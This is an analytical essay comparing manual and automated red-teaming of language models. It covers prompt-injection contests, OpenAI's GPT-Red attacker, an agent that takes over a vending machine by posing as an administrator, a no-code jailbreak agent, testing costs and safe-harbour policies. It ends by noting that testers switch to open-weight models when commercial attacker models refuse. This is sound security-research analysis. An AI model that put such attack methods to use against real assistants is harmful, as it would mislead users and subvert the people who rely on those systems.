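Research papers show almost the opposite pattern to Crucible. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 instances of red-teaming, of which 190 (83%) were works on automated approaches and only 38 were manual.

That figure describes what researchers publish. New attack algorithms appear in papers, but a consultant's week of testing a bank's chatbot usually ends in a confidential report, and Feffer and colleagues could use only public accounts. They searched for "automated red-teaming" as well as "red-teaming" but ran no matching search for manual work, which probably raised the automated total. Leaving out fixed jailbreak templates offset this somewhat, since replaying a saved list is the simplest kind of automation.

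The instances counted also vary enormously in size. A public contest with a million attempts would count as one manual instance if people wrote the attacks, while a paper that tries a new algorithm on a few hundred requests would count as one automated instance, even if nobody else ever uses the algorithm.

The review nevertheless contradicts any general claim that red-teaming research is mostly manual. It also led to an experiment that shows how much people contribute to automated tests. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions given to human testers in five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for different harms and levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks written in a single step didn't work, so the researchers used an existing method called PAIR, in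 which the attacker model reads the target's reply and revises its message.

The instructions made a clear difference even though the attacker and the method stayed the same, so the person who writes a page of instructions can affect thousands of attacks that she never sees. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those with explicit definitions of harm did worse. The researchers didn't vary length, examples and definitions independently, so something else about the five original texts may explain part of those differences.

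### Security firms and application developers

Consultants, and developers who build applications on other companies' models, probably do much of the everyday testing, but the evidence about them is the thinnest. The four companies that tested GPT-6 Astra all combined people with programs, but OpenAI chose them and gave them access that most consultants never get. In one set of interviews, 11 of 15 testers did not rely on tools. Both groups are too small and too atypical to represent the whole profession.

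Surveys could fill this gap, but the companies that pay for them often sell testing, as Cobalt does with its own survey of security staff. These companies have a stake in the results, because customers who believe tools are unreliable are more likely to hire human testers, and customers who believe manual testing is too slow are more likely to buy software. The wording of the questions also matters, because a team that tried garak once and a team that runs it every night can both say they use automated tools. Asking what share of last month's testing hours went into each method would be more informative.

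Tool makers often publish the number of downloads or stars on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. A star is a one-click bookmark, which people often give to a project they mean to try later.

Download counts are a closer measure of use, but they can overstate or understate it. Many companies test their software automatically whenever a programmer changes it, and each test may download its tools again. A team that makes 20 changes a day could produce more than 400 downloads a month without anyone looking at the results. A large bank might download a tool once and distribute it internally to 50 testers.

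Promptfoo's count of active developers avoids some of these problems, but it also includes people who use the tool for ordinary quality testing. Installing PyRIT doesn't imply automation, since a user can write every attack by hand in its browser interface.

Even an exact count of tool users wouldn't show what share of testers automate. That also requires the number of manual testers, and download figures don't include people who test a chatbot by typing into it. Some developers don't test for attacks at all, so rapid growth in downloads could mean either that manual testers are switching to tools or that developers who did no testing before have started using a scanner.

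### Where the claim holds

There is good evidence that most red-teamers on Crucible worked by hand up to early 2025, counting each person's effort on each challenge separately. The interviews suggest the same about a small number of other testers. Testers also still commonly use their own judgement to decide what to test and whether an unclear reply is a failure.

The claim that most red-teamers still attack language models by hand is doubtful for security consultants and application developers, because nobody has counted how many in a representative sample work that way. It is also doubtful for public contests, because organisers usually publish total attempts, which include an unknown number made by scripts.

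The claim that most red-teamers still attack language models by hand is out of date for OpenAI. Its testing was mostly manual in 2022, but by 2026 it combined work by human experts with automated searches on a scale people couldn't match. Anthropic and Microsoft also use both, but their accounts don't include enough detail for a similar estimate of scale. The claim is wrong for published research on red-teaming, which is mostly about automated methods.

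## Whether people or programs find more weaknesses

The low use of automated testing is puzzling only if it works better than manual testing. On Crucible, people who automated their attacks solved more challenges, but they chose their own methods and made far more attempts. A few studies offer a better test because they had people and programs attack the same targets. People did better in the studies from 2024 and 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that its private automated attacker, GPT-Red, had beaten people by a wide margin.

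A program could "find more" than a person by breaking more of its targets, by needing fewer attempts for each success, or by finding more kinds of weakness. Suppose a program makes 1,000 attempts on each of ten chatbots and breaks nine, always with the same trick. A person makes 20 attempts on each and breaks five, each with a different trick. The program broke more targets, but the person needed only 40 attempts per success, against more than 1,100 for the program, and learned more about what the developers have to fix.

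### Conversations in 2024

The data company Scale AI gave expert red-teamers a chat window like ChatGPT's and had them try to jailbreak models protected by four published defences. They succeeded much more often than six automated attacks did, according to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). They also extracted potentially dangerous biological knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to make it forget that knowledge.

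Scale AI collected 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or more than five prompts per conversation. Developers had mostly tested their defences against attacks that fit in a single message, and few automated attacks of the time could hold a conversation. The experts therefore had an advantage over programs even if they were no cleverer. Programs that use methods such as Crescendo can now hold conversations too, so the 2024 result is weak evidence about current tools.

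### A crowd against a search program

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had looked almost unbreakable in their developers' own tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several kinds of program and also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The contest and one of the programs overlapped in 29 scenarios. Each scenario combined a model, a defence and a task for an AI assistant, such as looking up who was invited to a meeting. The attacker had to use prompt injection to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, such as emailing a stranger. The test environment checked automatically whether the assistant had done it, and human judges settled appeals in the contest.

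The program keeps a pool of attacks and tries to improve them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new attacks. The program runs these against the target, and another model scores each outcome from 1 to 10. The scores distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, which a record of only success or failure would not.

At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts on each. But the program ran only once on each scenario, whereas several hundred people could work on it independently. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

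Nasr and colleagues conclude that people also needed fewer attempts, since the best participant used as few as 50. This conclusion is less convincing because each participant seems to have had a separate limit. If 300 people each made 50 attempts on a scenario, they would have made 15,000 in total, almost 19 times the program's maximum.

The contest's success rates per attempt don't settle whether people or programs find more weaknesses either. One defence, Spotlighting, uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. On four of six models, a larger share of attempts succeeded with Spotlighting than without it, though it probably didn't make those models easier to fool. Participants may have reused what they had learned on the undefended version. They also had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded, because the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200.

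Nasr and colleagues also compared their search program with a simpler automated method, a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each succeeded, from a larger set of 80. The last column gives the median for the scenarios where the search program succeeded.

| Target | Fixed attack | Search program | Attempts to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
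| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini behind a filter, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |

A developer who tried only the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini would have found nothing. A scanner such as garak has many attacks, so it might well have done better. Still, the differences between the fixed attack and the search program are much larger than the difference between the search program and the best individual, so it makes little sense to ask whether automation beats people without saying which kind of automation.

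### What people achieved in the arena

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a prompt-injection contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 and NIST helped analyse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 (3.2%).

The contest had 41 scenarios, each built around a partly completed task for an AI agent. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn to finish the task. Participants saw the result and could revise their text as often as they liked. These conditions made attacks easier, since a real attacker would rarely know so much about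 somebody else's assistant.

In most scenarios an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the attack needed more than 7 on all of them. One criterion was that the message gave the user no hint of what had happened. Participants could see whether an attempt looked promising before submitting it, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts.

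Claude Opus 4.5 resisted best, with only 0.5% of attempts succeeding, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. A model can therefore have a serious weakness even when few attempts succeed. Gray Swan's earlier contest, in spring 2025, had a similar overall rate, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts by Gray Swan's count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that an automated judge gave the first verdict in that contest and experts from UK AISI could rule on appeals.

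Averages also don't show the large differences between participants. The 50 most active people in the late-2025 contest accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant wrote a template that, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A program that beats the average attempt in this contest could still do worse than the people an employer would want to hire.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

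OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to find attacks on the agent in the company's web browser. GPT-Red extends that approach to many kinds of task. To build GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against other models that were learning to defend themselves.

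In its paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI describes each round of training roughly as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's files, and a defender to carry it out. It also picks a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data, and a place for the attack.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It can see what the defender did, and often how likely the defender was to produce each piece of its reply. It revises the attack and tries again.
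3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, and GPT-Red then earns nothing.
4. The defender meets a valid attack partway through its task, and the outcome determines the reward for each model.
5. The system adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In OpenAI's early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weak points. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on another.

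In a separate OpenAI experiment, even an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could use each reply to revise its next try than when it made the same number of independent tries. The gap grew with the number of tries.

Few others could repeat the full training, because OpenAI used about as much computing as it had for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

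### 84% against 13%

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the arena's scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI didn't say how many people took part, how many attempts each side made, or how long each side spent.

It is also unclear what the 13% measures. If OpenAI copied the whole arena, the figure can't be the share of scenarios that somebody broke. Dziemian and colleagues collected at most nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. Their collection has 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, so participants must have broken that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The participants' real success rate was probably higher, since GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave and they couldn't attack it in every scenario.

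In the paper, OpenAI calls the measure an average attack success rate. Its researchers removed the human attacks from a set of scenarios and had GPT-Red write replacements. The 13% is therefore probably the share of individual human attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1. People may have written many of those attacks for other models, but GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.1 and improve them before submitting one.

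GPT-Red's success rate was between six and seven times the human rate, but extra attempts alone can produce a gap of that size. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. An attacker with 100 attempts would therefore look about 13 times as good as an equally skilled attacker with one.

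In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better once it could test its attacks on the target. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of tests, and it tended to run more of them. So GPT-Red's lead over people came partly from access to the target and partly from training.

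The comparison was uneven in other ways. GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, possibly including GPT-5.1, while the people in the contest saw GPT-5.1 only under a false name. On the other hand, the contest ran GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning switched off, and OpenAI generally used a high reasoning setting when testing how well models resist attacks. If OpenAI did so here, GPT-Red may have faced a harder target than the contestants did.

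GPT-Red is very likely a better attacker than a typical contest participant, at least for prompt injection. It is unknown whether it would beat the best participants with an equal number of attempts. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything. GPT-Red has had less training in long conversations, jailbreaks and attacks that use images. Scale AI's experts did well in 2024 by jailbreaking models through long conversations, and OpenAI hasn't shown that GPT-Red can match people at this kind of attack.

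### The vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a working product, a vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. An AI agent called Vendy runs the machine, chatting with customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

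GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result.

This is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than a person, because OpenAI didn't report anyone trying the same three goals by hand. A red-teamer with the same simulation might have achieved them too. A company can build a simulated copy of its own product for a program to attack, but a consultant may have access only to the live version.

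In another test, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with the ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next and choose which task to attack. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. Special training may therefore matter less to a developer whose application has obvious weaknesses than to a laboratory that has already fixed them.

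### New kinds of weakness

The search program in the 2025 study tried many disguises, formats and languages, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was completely new. OpenAI likewise wrote in 2024 that automated attackers repeat known strategies. One remedy it proposed was to have a more capable model brainstorm goals for the attacker, but a person still chose the starting subject, such as illegal advice.

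OpenAI makes a stronger claim for GPT-Red, that an early version discovered a new class of attack in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. Participants in the late-2025 contest also found this method. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attempts into 27 strategies, one of which has the same name and much the same description. They found it in nearly 14,000 attempts. GPT-Red may well have discovered the method independently, which would be impressive for a program.

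OpenAI's researchers also looked through GPT-Red's attacks and judged them very diverse. Nobody has published a count of GPT-Red's strategies using the same 27 categories, so it is unknown whether GPT-Red uses more of them than the contest participants did.

A new way of attacking is also different from a new kind of weakness. In the arena, for example, the organisers decided in advance that the agent mustn't mark a critical email as read or open the user's garage door. A program could invent a hundred ways to make the agent open the door without discovering any other harm the agent might do. The red-teamers who noticed GPT-4o imitating a user's voice had found a problem that nobody had listed beforehand. None of these comparisons had people and programs look for whatever might be wrong, so they can't show which would find more kinds of weakness. OpenAI says people may still do better with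 new scenarios and new classes of attack.

### Public tools and private attackers

None of these studies compared people with garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo as a user would download them. The nearest substitute is the 2025 search program, which Nasr and colleagues based on OpenEvolve, an open-source program. They used a commercial model to write the attacks. A skilled team could build something similar, but it would have to write the attacking model's instructions and work out how to score near misses.

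That program broke more targets than two of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, but fewer than the crowd. This result and those from Crucible make it plausible that a good publicly available program will break more targets than a typical tester who gives up after a few messages. The evidence on success per attempt is much weaker. Manual attempts were far more productive on Crucible, and neither the 2025 contest nor OpenAI's test counted attempts in a way that allows a fair comparison. There is no good evidence that public tools find more kinds of weakness than people do.

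Only OpenAI's private attacker has shown a large advantage over human attacks on a modern, well-defended model. For a consultant who tests by hand, the available alternative may therefore be closer to GPT-5.5 with permission to test its attacks than to a program with an 84% success rate. That would still be useful, and such programs should improve as their underlying models do. The 2025 search program relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, so repeating the contest with a current model could easily reverse the result.

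A consultant also has to choose between a program and her own time, not between a program and 500 contestants. The best direct evidence for that choice is still the results of three people. A large laboratory can afford both a program and a crowd, and the industry still pays for crowds. Gray Swan, whose arena partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had run the contest five more times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

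## Skill and cost as explanations

Red-teamers have to learn and set up an automated tool before it saves them any time. This suggests two obvious explanations for the low use of automated testing. Many red-teamers may lack the skills the tools require, or automation may take more time than it saves for the amount of testing most people do.

### What the tools ask of a tester

According to the skill argument, many red-teamers work by hand because they lack the programming skill or the broad knowledge of attacks that automated tools require.

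Dheekonda and colleagues argue for the first premise by saying that PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo all require users to write code, set parameters and interpret output files. A PyRIT user also has to know which attacks suit her target and how to combine converters, and if her first attack fails she has to build another workflow. Dreadnode's own toolkit has more than 45 attack methods, 450 alterations and 130 judges. That makes over 20,000 possible pairs of method and alteration, and the tester also has to pick a judge.

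A tester also needs to know something about her target. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by IBM researchers, points out that attacks usually depend on specific knowledge, such as which languages the model handles. Without that knowledge, she can run a tool correctly and still get poor results.

Dreadnode sells an agent meant to remove these difficulties, so it has a reason to stress them. The premise is also less true than it was, because all three tools now have ready-made settings that need little or no programming. Testers mainly need to write code for unusual applications or rules, such as the online shop's rule about its discount code.

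The second premise is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have counted how many red-teamers can program. Laboratories recruit biologists for their knowledge of biology. The Singapore contest that probably supplied many of Crucible's players had a category for pre-university students. Rawat and colleagues note that anyone with a keyboard and some creativity can start attacking a model, which probably attracts people who would never have tried conventional security testing.

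Some members of OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers also take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. If a framework takes two working days to learn, that is more time than they spend on the network's work in a year.

### Skill on Crucible

Crucible's players already had sample code for connecting a program to the target, as Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) note in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, the source of the 5.2% figure. If making that connection were the main obstacle, many players should have automated their attacks, but few did.

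But sample code doesn't help much if the player can't program. She would still have to work out how to run it and how to add a loop. Crucible had plenty of beginners, and 41.1% of its users never solved a challenge. The low rate of automation is therefore good evidence that competent programmers weren't held back only by the lack of a connection to the target, but weak evidence about people who had never written a program.

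Only 1% of players automated the easiest challenge, pieceofcake, which 95% solved. This may be because it was quick to solve by hand, but that doesn't explain why automation was also rare on several very hard challenges.

| Challenge | Players | Share who solved it | Share who automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fragile | 449 | 11% | 1% |
| brig1 | 311 | 4% | 5% |
| brig2 | 153 | 7% | 3% |
| squeeze3 | 83 | 8% | 2% |
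| deeptweak | 33 | 27% | 48% |
| popcorn | 26 | 42% | 85% |

Almost nine in ten players failed on fragile, so they had a reason to try something else, but hardly any of them tried a program. Popcorn and deeptweak are the exceptions, although the sorting method may have inflated popcorn's rate. Both attracted few players, who were probably more experienced or more determined than average.

We would expect this pattern if only a small, skilled minority of players could automate, but also if most players didn't care very much. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and someone sending 18 messages doesn't need a program, whether or not she could write one. Dreadnode could have distinguished between these explanations by asking players who had failed on fragile why they hadn't written a script.

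### An agent that takes goals in plain language

In May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues presented an agent that does the programming for the tester. She types what she wants to test, and the agent chooses the attack methods, alterations and judges, writes a Python script, runs it and files the results. It retains the conversation, so she can ask for a different attack on the same target without describing the target again.

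In the case study, the agent attacked Meta's model Llama 4 Scout. It pursued 68 goals, such as getting the model to write a phishing email, using three attack methods on unaltered text and with four kinds of alteration. It ran 674 attacks with a total of 7,727 trials, or about 11 per attack. The test took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, but their results table classes only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, with 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals. The 85% is the number of "findings", 573, divided by the number of attacks. Full and partial jailbreaks come to only 421, so the other 152 findings must come from attacks that the table counts as refusals. The table also lists exactly 152 findings of low severity. The 59.5% figure is a better measure of how often the model did what the attacker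 asked, though it still depends on the judgments of Kimi K2, the language model that also wrote the attacks.

The case study does not validate the paper's subtitle, "From Weeks to Hours", because nobody did the same test the old way. Dheekonda and colleagues write that it directly validates the claim, but only the three hours were measured. The "weeks" are a seller's estimate of how long its competitors' tools take. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they acknowledge that there was no controlled comparison with expert testers and put a full assessment at days rather than weeks, based on Dreadnode's internal experience. A proper trial would give testers of similar experience the same target and goals, have half of them use the agent and half use PyRIT, and compare the hours they spent and the failures they confirmed.

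The task also suited the agent. Llama 4 Scout is a public model with a standard connection, and Dreadnode had already written the goals. The model was an easy target too: unaltered attacks on it succeeded 80% of the time, apparently by the same generous measure. To test the shop's chatbot, somebody would first have to arrange a connection and a test account, and explain the rule about the discount code.

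### What coding agents leave of the skill argument

The case study shows that a person can run a large automated test without writing code. Promptfoo's instruction files for Claude Code and Codex are meant to let people do the same, and any good coding agent could add a loop to Crucible's sample code within minutes. By late 2026, not knowing how to program is a poor reason to test by hand, at least for someone who has a coding agent and is allowed to use it for this work.

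The tester still has to recognise a bad test. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that their agent can misread a goal or choose a poor strategy, and reply that the tester can redirect it at every step, but she can do that only if she notices the mistake. Suppose an agent tests a shop's chatbot without logging in, and the chatbot answers every message by asking for an order number and a password. The results show 600 attempts and no failures. A tester who read three of the transcripts would see the problem at once, and a programmer who read the script might too, but someone who did neither would tell the shop that its chatbot was safe.

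So coding agents reduce the need for programming skill much more than the need to know what a good attack looks like. That favours manual testers, who have spent their time reading replies. If a lack of programming skill held them back, the use of automation should have risen sharply since the Crucible log ended in March 2025. Dreadnode could check this by running the same analysis on its 2026 traffic. If automation's share were still close to 5%, it would be hard to argue that this lack of skill was the main cause.

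### When automation pays for itself

The cost argument is that automation has a large fixed cost, which a small test doesn't recover. In symbols, automation pays when

n(m − a) > F

where n is the number of attempts the tester plans to make, m is the cost of a manual attempt, a is the cost of an automated one, and F is the cost of setting up the program.

Suppose a tester costs $100 an hour. She takes three minutes to write a message, send it and read the reply, so the cost of a manual attempt, m, is $5. Learning a framework and connecting it to the target takes her two working days, so the set-up cost, F, is $1,600. An automated attempt costs 15 cents for the attacker model, the target and the judge. Each automated attempt therefore saves $4.85, and automation becomes cheaper at about 330 attempts. If a coding agent cuts the set-up to one hour of her time, F falls to $100 and automation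 becomes cheaper at about 21 attempts. These prices are illustrative, but they show how much the break-even point depends on the set-up cost.

| Attempts planned | By hand | Program, $1,600 set-up | Program, $100 set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | $40 | $1,601 | $101 |
| 40 | $200 | $1,606 | $106 |
| 330 | $1,650 | $1,650 | $150 |
| 2,080 | $10,400 | $1,912 | $412 |

The first row uses the average manual effort on Crucible, eight attempts per challenge. At these prices, a program is worthwhile for so few attempts only if it takes less than 23 minutes to set up. A member of OpenAI's network who works ten hours a year could make about 200 manual attempts in that time. That is too few to justify spending two days learning a framework, but probably enough to justify an hour with a coding agent.

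The skill and cost explanations overlap because a lack of skill increases F. An experienced Python programmer might connect a framework to the shop's chatbot in an afternoon, while someone who had to learn Python first might need weeks. A coding agent reduces F for both of them, but it saves the beginner far more time.

Repeated tests spread the set-up cost. Suppose the shop's tester makes 40 attempts every week, after each change to the chatbot. If the program costs $1,600 to set up, it starts to save money overall in the ninth week. By the end of a year she has made 2,080 attempts, and the set-up has cost about $31 per weekly test. This is why automation makes more sense for a developer who retests the same product than for a consultant who sees each client once. The consultant can reuse what she has learned about the framework, but she has to connect it to each new target.

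The saving is smaller if the program needs regular repairs. Rawat and colleagues describe how quickly a target can change as developers retrain the model, edit its instructions or add documents for it to search. They also warn that even an update within the same family of models can make an old attack much less effective. Automating 40 attempts saves the shop $194 a week. If the tester spends half an hour a week updating the program, it becomes profitable in the twelfth week instead of the ninth. If she spends two hours, the repairs cost $200 a week and the program never becomes profitable.

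### The price of a find

The formula gives every attempt equal value, which suits a developer measuring a failure rate better than a tester looking for one successful attack.

On Crucible, players working by hand needed about 17 attempts per solve, and those using automation needed about 680. At the prices above, a solve would cost $85 by hand and $102 with a program, before any setup costs. The program would break even only if each attempt cost less than about 12 cents. This comparison is biased against automation, because players may have turned to programs after failing by hand, and many of their scripts were probably crude. When it succeeded, the search program that Nasr and colleagues tested needed a median of at most 82 attempts, depending on the target. At 15 cents each, 82 attempts would cost about $12, although a program that uses a strong model to write every attack costs more per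 attempt than a simple script.

The 15 cents also leaves out the time a person spends checking false alarms. In a test with many doubtful results, that time could easily cost more than the computing.

### Rate limits and suspended accounts

Many services limit how many messages a user can send per minute. Dreadnode's agent averaged about 43 trials a minute in its case study. With a limit of ten a minute, the test would have taken about 13 hours instead of three. The delay hardly matters if the program can run overnight, and an owner who has ordered the test can raise the limit. An outsider has to work within it, and limits may well become stricter, since Mulla and colleagues advise defenders to use them to make automated attacks more expensive.

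They also advise defenders to watch for signs of automated probing. A well-defended service may therefore treat a red-teamer's program as an attack and close her account. She then loses access to a model she may need for other work, and she might lose her prepaid credit.

The expected loss from a suspension can be added to F. Suppose automation raises the chance of a suspension by five percentage points and a suspension would cost the tester $2,000, for an expected loss of $100. Adding this raises the break-even point from about 330 attempts to about 350 if the set-up cost is $1,600, and from 21 to 42 if it is $100. As coding agents make programs cheaper to write, the risk of losing an account becomes a larger part of the decision.

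Companies do suspend people by mistake. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a security researcher who used OpenAI's services to study the software of his own Samsung television. On 23 October he announced that OpenAI had closed his account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised. An OpenAI employee said that such blocks were mostly accidental and that it was hard to separate abuse from acceptable use. The case is only indirect evidence about red-teamers, because the researcher was studying a television rather than attacking a language model. But a program that sends hundreds of forbidden requests to a chatbot surely looks more like abuse than his work did.

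### The search for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposed protections for outside researchers. It reported that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The companies' terms of service banned much of the testing that outside researchers wanted to do, so researchers could also fear a lawsuit. Some waited to see what happened to others, or chose harmless subjects over important ones. These observations came from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues. They are credible as first-hand accounts, but they can't show how common suspensions were.

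Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect the researchers who do such work from losing their accounts. To keep criminals from claiming this protection, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect, or offer researchers a transparent appeal after a suspension.

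Automated testers need protection from account closure more than manual testers do. A promise not to sue does little for someone whose program stops working after 50 messages because the company has closed her account.

Companies were slow to respond. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), published the following February, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that developers' policies often discouraged outside testing.

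The strongest commitment so far is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, companies that sign promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. That includes both of the protections that Longpre and colleagues had asked for. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

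- They must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They must not deliberately misuse confidential user data.
- They must not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.
- They must not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, under which it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

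Signatories also promise these evaluators free access, which reduces the cost of each attempt as well as the risk. But the promise covers few people, and doesn't help a consultant testing a bank's chatbot or a student experimenting at home. Evaluators have to apply, and the company sets the criteria. The chairs who led the drafting assumed only about five to 15 companies would have the obligations in this chapter.

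In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. If the online shop adopted it, the shop could authorise an attack on its chatbot but couldn't waive the rules of the company that supplies the underlying model, which might still close the account.

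Testers in the US also face some legal uncertainty. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, a tester who gets a chatbot to produce hateful text may not have broken into anything or found a security flaw in the usual sense.

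According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside research through their own programmes. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. This is sensible for a conventional flaw, which one demonstration can prove, but not for measuring how often a language model fails, which takes repeated attempts. A cautious tester might read the policy as a reason to stop after the first success, and she would then have little reason to automate her attacks.

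The question was still open in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends conditional protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and suggests that developers offer it by contract without waiting for legislation. In June, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) still called safe-harbour protections essential and concluded that the reporting of AI flaws "is not working at present". It examined 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and found that a researcher whose attack works on several companies' models usually has to report it to each one separately. Each weakness found adds to this work, so a tester whose program finds 20 has much more paperwork than one who finds two by hand.

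Legal risk probably doesn't explain much of the overall adoption gap. Crucible's players had permission to attack, no account with a model supplier to lose and no flaws to report, yet most still worked by hand. Legal risk better explains why independent researchers work by hand when they test commercial models without an invitation. Manual testing doesn't remove their risk, but it attracts less attention.

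### Attacker models that refuse, and computing budgets

An automated test can also fail because the attacker model refuses to attack. The best available evidence concerns ordinary software. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports that safeguards in commercial models have begun to hinder people who look for software flaws. A model may refuse to analyse how someone could exploit a flaw even when the researcher has the owner's permission. It could easily refuse to write a jailbreak too, since it can't check whether the target's owner has agreed.

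Occasional refusals add little to the cost. If the attacker model refused half of all requests, and each refusal cost as much as a full attempt, the cost of a usable attempt would double to 30 cents, and the break-even point would rise from 330 attempts to about 340. Finding a model that cooperates is more expensive, because each hour of the tester's time adds $100 to the set-up cost and about 21 attempts to the break-even point.

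One solution is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that researchers who study their own devices are moving to such models. Kimi K2, Dreadnode's attacker in the case study, is also open-weight. A tester who runs the attacker on her own computer doesn't risk losing an account for what she asks it to write, although the target's owner can still block her. She does need to own or rent suitable hardware.

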